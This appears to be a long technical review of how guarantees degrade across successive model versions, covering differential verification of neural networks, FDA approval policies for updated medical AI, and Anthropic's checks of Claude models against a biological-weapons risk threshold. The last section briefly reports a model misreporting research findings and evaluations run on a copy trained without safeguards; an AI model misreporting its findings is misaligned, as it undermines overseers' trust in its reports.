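The first two conditions do not imply each other. If the scores for the top two classes change from 5.00 and 4.99 to 4.99 and 5.00, each score has changed by only 0.01, but the predicted class is different. Doubling every score keeps the predicted class the same but can change the scores by a large amount.

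In the worst case, comparing two networks is about as hard as verifying one. Proving ε-equivalence was already known to be coNP-complete (the counterpart of NP-complete for proving that no counterexample exists). Teuber and colleagues proved that Top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete and that δ-Top-1 equivalence is at least as hard.

To keep the third check manageable, VeryDiff replaces the confidence threshold with a minimum lead over every other class. For a confidence of δ, that lead is ln(δ/(1 − δ)), or about 2.2 when δ is 90%. The replacement is exact for two classes, but with five, a lead of 2.2 can mean a confidence of only 69%. In such cases VeryDiff also checks some inputs that the definition excludes, so it can report false counterexamples.

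The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, the recent competition winner, which received each pair of networks joined into one. The third test uses networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a network must be very small to keep up with the data.

| Test | Queries | Proofs, VeryDiff | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 121 |
| MNIST, ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 175 |
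| Particle jets, δ-Top-1 | 1,600 | 77 | 18 |

VeryDiff was typically over 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on the particle-jet queries that both tools proved. But Teuber and colleagues ran both tools on a single processor thread, and α,β-CROWN is better suited to graphics processors. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62.

There were only 77 proofs, mainly because most of the particle-jet properties were false. VeryDiff found real counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries. Some of the pruned networks dropped from about 75% accuracy to below 50%, so it isn't surprising that they disagreed with the originals even on inputs classified with high confidence.

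### Why tracking the difference doesn't help with the top class

Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without the third zonotope, so that it subtracted one of the remaining two from the other. The table shows how many properties each variant proved.

| Test | With difference tracking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned, ε-equivalence | 150 | 149 |
| MNIST, pruned, ε-equivalence | 352 | 23 |
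| MNIST, pruned and retrained, ε-equivalence | 484 | 106 |
| MNIST, pruned, Top-1 | 885 | 895 |
| MNIST, pruned and retrained, Top-1 | 1,401 | 1,433 |

Tracking the difference greatly helped to prove ε-equivalence on MNIST, but slightly reduced the number of Top-1 proofs. To see why, suppose the verifier has proved that an update lowers the chosen class's lead over a rival by at most d.

- For Top-1 equivalence, the old lead may be barely above zero. The new lead could then be close to −d, which would mean a different choice. The bound on the difference can't rule this out, however small d is, unless it shows that the lead never falls.
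- For δ-Top-1 equivalence with δ = 90%, the old lead is at least 2.2. The new lead is at least 2.2 − d, so the choice is certain to be the same if d is less than 2.2.

Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to differential verification in general, not just to zonotopes. In the Top-1 tests, the extra zonotope took up time that VeryDiff could have spent splitting the input region.

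On the particle-jet networks, VeryDiff proved 77 properties with difference tracking and 73 without, but the extra proofs were for more useful thresholds. In one case it proved agreement at 90% confidence in five minutes, whereas without difference tracking it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten. The advantage shrank as the threshold approached 100%, where the property applies to very few inputs.

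### Which guarantees carry over along a chain

All of these tests compare one network with one altered copy. A developer with a series of versions also needs to know whether passing the test at every step implies anything about how the last version compares with the first.

Top-1 equivalence is transitive. If versions 0 and 1 choose the same class on every specified input, and versions 1 and 2 do too, then so do versions 0 and 2, and the same holds for any number of updates. But this does not prevent migration. If the specification requires class A, the lead of class A can fall from 3 to 0.01 while every version still chooses A.

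If each update keeps outputs within ε of the previous version's, an output can still move by almost nε after n updates, as under the step limit described earlier. ACAS Xu scores run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in these tests, so ten updates with a tolerance of 0.05 could move a score by half its range. The lead of one advisory over another could change by twice as much.

Agreement on confident inputs may not carry over at all. Suppose three networks choose between classes A and B, and each network's scores are constant across the specified region.

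| Version | Score for A | Score for B | Choice | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | A | 95% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | A | 60% |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | B | 95% |

With δ = 90%, the definition gives these results:

- Version 1 passes against version 0. Version 0 is confident, and both choose A.
- Version 2 passes against version 1. Version 1 is only 60% confident, so the condition doesn't apply to any input.
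- Version 2 fails against version 0. Version 0 is confident in A, but version 2 chooses B.

Two approved updates have changed the network's output from a confident A to an equally confident B. Teuber and colleagues describe the first network in a comparison as one that the developer already trusts. In a chain of updates, each new version replaces the trusted network for the next comparison. The check applies only where the trusted network is confident, and the new version can lose that confidence.

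The developer could also require version 1 to be at least 90% confident wherever version 0 was. Agreement would then carry over, because the second check would cover every input that the first did. However, this applies the same threshold to both versions, so tracking the difference stops helping for the same reason as with Top-1 equivalence. The proof is easier when the new version has to meet a lower standard than the old one, but that lower standard also stops agreement from carrying over.

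A compromise is to let the required lead fall a little with each update. A confidence of 99% means a lead of about 4.6. If no update lowers the lead by more than 1, the choice on those inputs cannot change for four updates. After that, the developer has to compare the new version with version 0 directly. That check works for all three kinds of equivalence, but the proof may be harder because the weights have changed over more updates.

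### Splitting on the difference between neurons

VeryDiff refines its bounds by splitting inputs. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead split on the difference between paired neurons. Their tool, SABRE, compares one network's outputs on two inputs, not the outputs of two versions. It tries to prove that close inputs always produce close outputs.

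Each neuron has one value for the first input and another for the second. SABRE splits the problem into two cases, according to which value is larger. In a tiny example, an ordinary split on whether one ReLU is on or off bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on which of that neuron's two values is larger raised the lower bound to −0.067.

SABRE is incomplete because knowing which of two values is larger doesn't determine whether either ReLU is on. For example, 3 and 1 still differ by 2 after the ReLU, but −1 and −3, which also differ by 2, both become 0.

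Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems. They first ran RaVeN, an existing verifier that doesn't split, and then tried to solve the remaining problems with SABRE and with two methods that split individual neurons. The last column of the table gives the better of those two methods for each set.

| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting individual neurons |
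|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

To adapt SABRE to two versions, a developer would have to change how it carries the difference through a layer. With one set of weights, SABRE can multiply the incoming difference by the weights. With two sets, it would also need the extra term from ReluDiff's rule, (w′ − w)s, and a similar term for changed biases. It would need new formulas for choosing which neuron to split, because the current ones assume both runs use the same weights. The inputs would be easier to handle, since their difference would be zero.

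The adapted tool might not be fast. On CIFAR-10, SABRE did worst when the two inputs had to be very close, solving 5 problems while the other methods solved 16 each. With the largest allowed distance, it solved 8 and they solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that splitting on differences is less effective when the differences are small, and a light update to a network would usually produce small differences.

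*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) makes the reverse adaptation, applying VeryDiff's method for two networks to one network with two inputs.

### Regressions and one-sided limits

All three kinds of equivalence can block improvements. If the old version misclassifies an image, Top-1 equivalence requires the new one to give the same wrong label. Developers often only want to prevent regression errors, which are inputs that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

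The corresponding condition is that wherever the old version chooses the correct class, the new version does too. VeryDiff's method could check this with a small change. For Top-1 equivalence, it solves a separate optimisation problem for each pair of a class the old version might choose and a different class the new version might switch to. With ten classes, that makes 90 problems for each piece of the input region. If the correct class is known, the method only needs to solve the nine in which the old version chooses that class.

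If each version meets this condition relative to the one before it, an input that version 0 gets right stays right in every later version. But if a verifier has already proved the old version right on the whole region, the condition is the same as the ordinary check. It adds something only where the old version was right on some inputs and wrong on others. It also applies the same threshold to both versions, so tracking the difference is unlikely to make the proof faster.

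Tracking the difference is more promising for limits on the margin. In ReluDiff's small example, the change in output is between −0.53 and 6.81. If the specification sets a minimum output, the new version is at most 0.53 closer to that minimum than the old one on any input. If it sets a maximum, the new version could be up to 6.81 closer. A check that the output changes by no more than 1 in either direction would fail in both cases, although the update is nearly harmless in the first.

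A developer could therefore use these tools to check the input-by-input limit described earlier, which allows any movement away from the edge but only a certain amount towards it. If every update meets the strictest form, "no closer to the edge than before", the last version is no closer to the edge than the first. This form is also the hardest to prove, because the check fails if the bound is even slightly loose. Even with a minimum output, the update in the example would fail it, since −0.53 is below zero. Allowing a small movement towards the edge makes the proof easier, but the allowances add up over a series of updates, as they do with any step limit.

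### How large a network and how large an update

The largest network in the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff tests was an MNIST classifier with four layers of 1,024 ReLUs. ReluDiff proved 22 of 100 properties for it when every pixel could change by up to 3 of its 255 grey levels. NeuroDiff could handle changes of up to 6 levels. In both cases, the update only reduced the weights from 32 bits to 16. Teuber and colleagues left these network pairs out of their tests because none of the available equivalence tools fully accounts for rounding errors.

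Proofs that cover much more than the surroundings of one image have so far needed much smaller networks. The particle-jet classifiers had between 40 and 160 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues tested networks of similar size that identify varieties of rice, and found that difference tracking saved the most time when the weights had changed little. It saved less time when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two. They suggest that developers who plan to verify updates this way make their networks wider instead of deeper.

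Retraining makes the proofs harder but not impossible. Teuber and colleagues pruned 21% or 51% of the weights in several MNIST networks and retrained them to recover their accuracy. VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence for 484 of 3,200 queries, found counterexamples for 310, and reached no answer within two minutes on each of the rest. These networks were relearning the same task. When a network learns new classes and forgets old ones, as in Pham and Sun's chains, the two versions may actually behave differently, and a better verifier would only find the counterexamples faster.

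Researchers do check equivalence for much larger models. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of the same model in different software frameworks. It also describes TrainVerify, which verifies that splitting the training of a large language model across many machines doesn't change the computation. These methods show that two programs carry out the same calculation, so they don't apply to an update that changes the weights.

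## Simulated approval policies for medical software, and the law that followed

In drug research, too, losses can build up over a series of comparisons that all pass, which researchers call bio-creep. It comes from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by less than a set amount. A slightly worse drug can still be worth approving if, say, it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Statisticians call the set amount the non-inferiority margin, but it is called the "tolerance" here to avoid confusion with the margin of a network version.

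Suppose that drug A cures 80% of patients, that 62% recover without treatment, and that the tolerance is 5 percentage points. Each new drug is 4 points worse than the one before it.

| Drug | Compared with | Cure rate | Loss in this trial | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | – | – |
| B | A | 76% | 4 | 4 |
| C | B | 72% | 4 | 8 |
| D | C | 68% | 4 | 12 |
| E | D | 64% | 4 | 16 |
| F | E | 60% | 4 | 20 |

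All five trials can succeed even if drug F works less well than no treatment. If researchers had compared every drug with drug A, drug C would have failed.

### Updates to diagnostic software

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether bio-creep could affect diagnostic software. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only locked algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update their software under a procedure agreed in advance, but it did not specify what test an update must pass.

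Feng and colleagues think the risk is greater for software than for drugs because software is much easier to change. They also point out that manufacturers sometimes change a product without improving it, because competitors find it harder to compare their own products with one that keeps changing, and because a supposedly new version may sell better.

The simulated devices give a yes-or-no diagnosis. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a device detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. ContaCT, a real device that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%.

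An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than the tolerance and at least one of them rises. With a tolerance of 5 points and ContaCT as the current model:

- 84% sensitivity and 91% specificity would be acceptable;
- 81% and 95% would not, because sensitivity falls by 6 points;
- 86% and 88% would not, because neither measure rises.

A series of updates can make both measures worse, even though the last condition requires every loss to come with some gain. Suppose a model starts at 80% on both. The first update changes sensitivity to 77.5% and specificity to 81.25%, and the second changes both to 78.75%. Each update is acceptable compared with the model before it, but the final model is worse than the first on both measures. The same could happen to a network with two verified properties if the developer allowed a smaller margin on one in return for a larger margin on the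 other.

### Four approval policies

An approval policy has to estimate a model's true sensitivity from patient data. This makes approval a problem of online hypothesis testing, in which new hypotheses keep arriving and the tester has to decide on each without knowing how many will follow. The hypothesis for each candidate is that it is not acceptable, and the policy approves the candidate if the data give strong enough evidence against that hypothesis. At a test level of 5%, an unacceptable candidate has at most a 5% chance of approval.

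Feng and colleagues call an approval policy an automatic algorithmic change protocol, or aACP. They compared four:

- **aACP-Baseline** tests each candidate against the first approved model, at a level of 5%.
- **aACP-Reset** tests each candidate against the current model, also at 5%.
- **aACP-BAC** tests each candidate against every model approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals, the "bad approval count". A bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model.
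- **aACP-BABR** makes the same comparisons but tolerates more bad approvals when the device is improving. The letters stand for "bad approval and benchmark ratios".

To keep errors rare, aACP-BAC sets a fixed limit on the combined significance levels of its tests. In the simulations, the levels of all the tests that count towards a window of 15 time points could add up to at most 0.2. Split evenly among 15 tests, this would give each a level of about 0.013. Once a test has left the window, the policy can use that test's share of the limit again.

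The policy compares each candidate with the approved models, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison the candidate fails. Testing in this order means the policy doesn't have to divide the error level among the comparisons. It can approve an unacceptable candidate only by wrongly passing it on the first comparison it should fail, which happens no more often than the error level allows. The policy can also check the data several times before deciding on a candidate, with a correction for the repeated checks.

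If aACP-BAC makes no mistakes, neither measure can fall more than 5 points below the best level that any approved model has reached. This is stricter than comparing only with version 0. If successive versions had margins of 10, 12 and 6, the last would pass a limit of 5 measured from version 0, since it is only 4 below the first, but it would fail the stricter rule because it is 6 below the best. A developer could use the same rule for verified networks by storing the highest margin so far.

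The other policy, aACP-BABR, also keeps a record of benchmarks. To become a new benchmark, an approved model must be better than the last benchmark on at least one measure and no worse on the other. Each new benchmark adds to the budget, so a window with three new benchmarks allows up to 0.8 expected bad approvals instead of 0.2. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the approval count by alternating between two models. For example, if one model has 80% sensitivity and 82% specificity and the other has 82% sensitivity and 80% specificity, each is acceptable compared with the other.

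### When candidates get worse

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a tolerance of 5 points. In the first, they tried to cause bio-creep. At each of 200 time points, the manufacturer proposed a model that was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In the second, the proposed models improved for 15 time points and then alternated between ten time points of decline and ten of improvement, for 100 time points in all.

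The table gives averages over the runs. The number of approved models includes the first one. Specificity followed the same pattern as sensitivity.

| Policy | Steady decline: models approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: models approved | Ups and downs: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 1 | 78.8% | 1 | 69.7% |
| aACP-Baseline | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
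| aACP-Reset | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| aACP-BAC | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| aACP-BABR | 1.9 | 77.7% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

Under steady decline, aACP-Reset lost about 7 points on both measures. Feng and colleagues say bio-creep occurred consistently under this policy, though they report averages, not the share of runs in which performance fell. The other three policies usually approved one update and then stopped, because the next candidate was worse than the first model on both measures.

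The ranking reversed when the candidates' performance rose and fell. aACP-Baseline compares candidates only with the first model, which was weak, so it kept approving candidates that were better than the first model but worse than ones it had approved since. It ended about 5 points below the other three policies, which also compare candidates with the current model and so almost never approved a worse one. Of these three, aACP-Reset did slightly better than the two with error control because its tests are less strict.

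These simulations show which models the policies approve, not how often manufacturers would propose worse ones. Feng and colleagues designed the candidates to stress-test the policies, but they also give ordinary reasons why a model might get worse. A manufacturer may want a cheaper device that needs fewer measurements, or may repeatedly overfit its models to the training data.

### When candidates get better

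A policy that approved nothing would also prevent bio-creep, so Feng and colleagues checked how quickly each policy accepted good updates. In one simulation, the manufacturer retrained a simple model as patient data accumulated over 40 time points. In another, which ran for 20 time points, every candidate was 4 points better than the current model on both measures. The table also includes a policy that approves everything.

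| Policy | More data: models approved | More data: average sensitivity | Large gains: models approved | Large gains: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 1 | 57.4% | 1 | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | 39 | 92.2% | 19 | 79.0% |
| aACP-Baseline | 22.1 | 84.5% | 17.2 | 77.9% |
| aACP-Reset | 4.5 | 84.0% | 4.4 | 77.1% |
| aACP-BAC | 3.2 | 82.5% | 4.0 | 75.3% |
| aACP-BABR | 3.5 | 82.5% | 4.0 | 75.7% |

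These are averages over the whole period, so a policy that takes longer to approve a better model scores lower. Error control made less than 2 points of difference compared with aACP-Reset. By the end, every policy that allowed updates had reached a sensitivity of 95–96% in the first simulation and about 80% in the second. (The paper's text mentions a 4% gap between the final models under aACP-BABR and aACP-Reset in the second simulation, but its table gives 80.2% for both.)

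A policy that skips several small updates can approve a later one that includes all their gains, so a low number of approvals doesn't mean that patients missed most of the improvement. Small gains are also harder to detect statistically than large ones, so waiting makes the decision easier.

Even with error control, a budget of 0.2 per window allows two or three bad approvals over 200 time points. Extending the window to cover the device's whole life would fix this, but the policy would never get its budget back and would eventually be unable to approve anything. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

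### Losses that a proof prevents and losses that it permits

Performance can fall under these policies for two reasons. The first is statistical error. If a manufacturer proposes 20 unacceptable candidates and each has a 5% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A sound proof avoids this problem, however many candidates a developer submits.

The second reason is that the rule itself permits losses. Feng and colleagues built each candidate in the steady-decline simulation to be acceptable compared with the current model, so all the damage under aACP-Reset could have happened without any statistical error. Uncertainty slowed the decline, because a gain of 1.25 points is hard to confirm and the policy therefore approved only about nine of roughly 200 updates. A perfect test would have approved all of them, as the approve-everything policy did, and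 under that policy the device always became completely uninformative.

Replacing statistical tests with proofs would therefore speed up this kind of decline, just as a precise verifier lets a network get closer to the limit of its specification than a loose one does.

Of the two results, the one for aACP-Baseline is more relevant here because aACP-Baseline, like an unchanged specification, compares each candidate with a fixed standard. A fixed standard limits the total decline, which aACP-Reset does not, but it doesn't protect improvements in later versions. When candidates' performance rose and fell, aACP-Baseline ended with a sensitivity of 74.9%, although better models had been available. Its approvals were mostly correct because 74.9% is still better than the first model's 69.7%. Similarly, a network whose margin rises from 4 to 10 and then falls to 1 passes the unchanged check every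 time.

The result for aACP-Reset applies to methods that replace the reference after each update, such as computing a new certified box around every version. But the sizes of the simulated losses don't predict how fast a margin would fall, because sensitivity and specificity are averages over patients, whereas a margin describes the worst input the specification covers.

### When the patients change

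The policies with error control assume that the patient population stays roughly the same. Feng and colleagues tested this with candidates that were always worse than the current model on average, but whose performance rose and fell over time. When all the models' performance rose and fell together, aACP-BAC correctly approved almost no updates. When it rose and fell at different times, a bad candidate could temporarily look better than the current model, and the policy approved 0.8 updates on average. Final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the first model left unchanged.

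This problem affects a formal proof less. The proof covers every input in the specified region, so it stays valid if some of those inputs become more common. It stops being enough only when patients start producing inputs outside the region.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method for approving updates when the patient population changes. The method considers a family of approval policies rather than one fixed policy. The policies differ in how much evidence they require before approving an update and in how far they rely on past data to predict future performance. As results from new patients arrive, the method gives more weight to the policies that have performed well.

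The method can average the predictions of several models instead of choosing one. It can also decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss, δ. This option makes it possible to guarantee that the average loss over the whole period is at most δ + ε, where ε is a tolerance. For example, if losses run from 0 to 1, δ is 0.10 and ε is 0.02, the average loss is at most 0.12. The guarantee also requires the population to change gradually, with a known limit on how much any candidate's average loss can rise from its recent level.

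In simulations and on real data, the method learned to abstain when drops in performance were common and to approve good updates quickly when the population was stable. However, Feng's guarantee limits the average loss to a fixed level and doesn't compare versions. The average loss could therefore rise from 0.03 to 0.12 and stay within the limit, much as a new version can meet an unchanged specification by a smaller margin.

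### When the test data stay the same

All of these policies test each candidate only on data collected after the manufacturer proposed it. Collecting and labelling new patient data takes time, so a manufacturer may prefer to reuse an old test set, which adds another source of error. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80% and the test set contains 1,000 patients. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 82.4% by luck. A manufacturer that approves it and repeats the process will see its scores rise even though the device is no more accurate.

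Machine learning competitions have a similar problem because competitors submit many models for scoring on the same data. Feng and colleagues note that methods exist for ranking such submissions reliably, but these methods can't evaluate an update that uses a new measurement, such as an extra blood marker, if the old data doesn't include it.

Checking successive versions against one specification also reuses the same test, but no version can pass a proof by luck.

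### Predetermined change control plans

US law now allows a version of what the FDA proposed in 2019. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

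Section 515C applies to medical devices in general, not just those that use AI. The device has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so the first version must be good enough by itself. The FDA may also require the plan to include:

- labelling that users need as the device changes;
- notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan;
- performance requirements for the changes.

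FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (latest edition August 2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact, as the previous edition did. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the guidance also covers which changes still require a new submission.

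The earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out these three parts in detail:

- The **description of modifications** lists a limited number of specific changes. It says how often updates will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the criteria for acceptance in advance.
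- The **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The testing methods should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which combines the comparisons in aACP-Baseline and aACP-Reset. An appendix includes a broader question about how the manufacturer will show equal or better performance than "previously validated versions, including the original version". This is closer to aACP-BAC.

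One of the FDA's examples closely resembles Feng and colleagues' definition of an acceptable update. A manufacturer wants to retrain an alarm for intensive-care patients to reduce false alarms. The false-alarm rate has to fall significantly, and sensitivity has to stay within a set tolerance of the original device's. Because each update is compared with the original device, losses in sensitivity can't add up to more than the tolerance over repeated updates. The example doesn't specify the tolerance because it depends on the device.

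In a second version of the example, the retrained model can also predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan didn't include it, so the device needs a new submission. A plan therefore limits the kinds of change as well as the loss of performance, which can catch changes that a numerical limit would miss.

Under the guidance, manufacturers should provide a statistical plan for each modification, whereas aACP-BAC limits errors over a whole series of modifications. Manufacturers who reuse test data should also explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. If an update fails its test, the manufacturer must normally record the failure and abandon the update, but may test again if an analysis shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if, for example, a server crashed during the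 test, but every extra attempt gives a bad update another chance to pass.

Updates that differ between hospitals complicate these comparisons. If two hospitals start with the same model and each adapts it to its own patients, each has its own last version, while the original remains a shared reference. An average over all hospitals could also hide a loss of performance at one of them.

The guidance isn't legally binding, but an authorised plan is. A device that departs from its plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek an injunction or have it seized.

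More guidance is likely. In a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an international forum of medical device regulators has also published guidance on change control plans for software, which aims to make national rules more alike.

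### Chains of cleared devices

Bio-creep could also happen between products. Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA has cleared the new device, it can become the predicate for another. If each device uses the one cleared just before it as its predicate, the chain has the same structure as aACP-Reset.

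Change control plans could have made this worse. Suppose the FDA clears device A with a sensitivity of 90%, and updates under the device's plan reduce its sensitivity to 88%. If a rival could use the updated version as its predicate, changes that the FDA had never reviewed individually would lower the standard for other products.

Section 515C(c) prevents this by requiring that the rival be compared with the version of device A that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. The rival therefore has to match the version with 90% sensitivity. The law also allows the FDA to clear a plan only if the changed device would remain substantially equivalent to its own predicate.

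A later clearance can make an updated version an eligible predicate. Suppose the manufacturer of device A wants to add a feature that its plan doesn't cover, so it files a new 510(k) for the current version, including the earlier updates. If the FDA clears it, the version with 88% sensitivity becomes eligible. This is similar to the suggestion in an earlier section that replacing a reference version should require more justification than an ordinary update.

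The protection the extra step gives depends on how closely the FDA examines the accumulated changes. Under the 2024 guidance, the manufacturer should summarise the updates made under the old plan, and the FDA needs to understand how the device performs now. But the agency doesn't intend to review again whether each update was adequate. Its main safeguard is comparing the current version with a predicate that excludes any changes made under the predicate's own plan.

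Like a step limit, that comparison restricts the loss in each round but not the total loss over a chain of rounds. Section 515C sets no numerical limit on how much a device can differ from its predicate, and it doesn't require a comparison with the first device in the chain.

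## Records of general-purpose models checked against fixed risk thresholds

Formal verifiers can't yet handle networks as large as the largest language models, so developers check these models with tests and expert judgement. A verdict that such a model is below a risk threshold is an informed opinion, not a proof. The records of these verdicts show how repeated checks work in practice, but they don't show what a verifier guarantees.

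Anthropic publishes a system card with the results of its safety tests for each major release of its Claude models. It compares those results with thresholds from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known types of weapon. Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having crossed CB-1. The second, CB-2, concerns new types of weapon. Anthropic assessed at least five models against CB-2 between April and November 2026 and judged that none had crossed it.

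Developers intend each leading language model to be more capable than the last, so it is normal for new models to move somewhat closer to a capability threshold. Nobody can calculate how far a model is from the CB-2 threshold, because it is described in words.

### Verdicts on four models

In June 2026, Anthropic defined CB-2 as a model's ability to substitute for experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A model meets this threshold if it would enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic used this definition for three consecutive models, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The table also includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged against an earlier definition.

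| Model | CB-2 threshold | Main results | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Significant help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Experts' median rating of the model's help was 2 out of 4, and none gave a 4 | Not crossed | Weak open-ended reasoning and strategic judgement |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Can replace scarce experts | Two of three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams | Not crossed, but "near the border" | Few original ideas, poor strategic judgement |
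| Opus 5 (July) | Same as June | Matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on automated tests | Not crossed | Weaker than Mythos 5 at long, open-ended work |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Same as June | Specialist teams slightly ahead; biology experts' median rating was 2 | Not crossed | Same weaknesses as Mythos 5, plus misreported research findings and unrealistic technical plans |

The results came closest to the threshold in June. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but it called this verdict much less clear than earlier ones and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic restricted access to the model's advanced biology abilities.

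The strongest evidence came from a planning exercise about protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with a person skilled at using language models. Each pair had 16 hours and could use Mythos 5. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist did better than every pair with one.

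Six teams are too few to measure the value of expertise precisely. If both kinds of team were equally good, the non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The result is consistent with Mythos 5 having cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but also with the specialists having kept a small one.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best non-specialist team also beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic considered the newer model modestly more capable overall. With so few teams, chance is a simpler explanation for the specialists' higher scores than the newer model being further from replacing experts.

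### Changes to the threshold and the tests

The April definition was too loose for its purpose. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the people in question by making them more productive in general. It said it had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert. It judged the model by that standard and expected to revise the wording.

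The June definition made this standard explicit and dropped the comparison with COVID-19. It therefore became stricter about the help a model must give but less strict about the scale of the harm. Because the verdicts before and after the change used different thresholds, a comparison against an unchanged threshold has to start in June.

The tests kept changing after June. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks virology questions that include images. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, both outside organisations, created it, and Anthropic runs it on each new model. Before assessing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated its version of the test to suit newer models, then rescored two older models.

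| Model | Score on the original version | Score on the updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.58 |

The update reversed the order of Mythos 5 and Opus 5, although neither model had changed. The differences are small, and Anthropic doesn't consider them meaningful. But comparing Opus 5's original score of 0.59 with Mythos 5.1's updated score of 0.58 would suggest a slight decline, while the two models' updated scores show a slight rise.

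This test also can't measure how close a model is to CB-2. Human experts average 0.221, less than half the score of any model in the table, so a model can score far above the experts and still be unable to replace them in a real project.

Another test asks models to design DNA for ten disease-causing organisms. Mythos 5 succeeded for two of the ten, Opus 5 for seven and Mythos 5.1 for one. The highest level of concern required complete success with only one organism in June and July, but with all ten in September. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work.

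The human tests changed too. For Opus 5, Anthropic used only automated tests. For Mythos 5.1, it brought back expert reviewers and the planning exercise, but its list of tests no longer included a trial from June in which teams had tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack. (None of the five plans in June had survived expert scrutiny without critical gaps.)

For Mythos 5.1, the reviewers generally worked with an earlier copy of the model, trained without the usual safeguards so that it would rarely refuse. Anthropic argues that the copy was representative, but suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the released model's, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the verdict. If Anthropic's suspicion is right, the released model is closer to the threshold than the review suggested.

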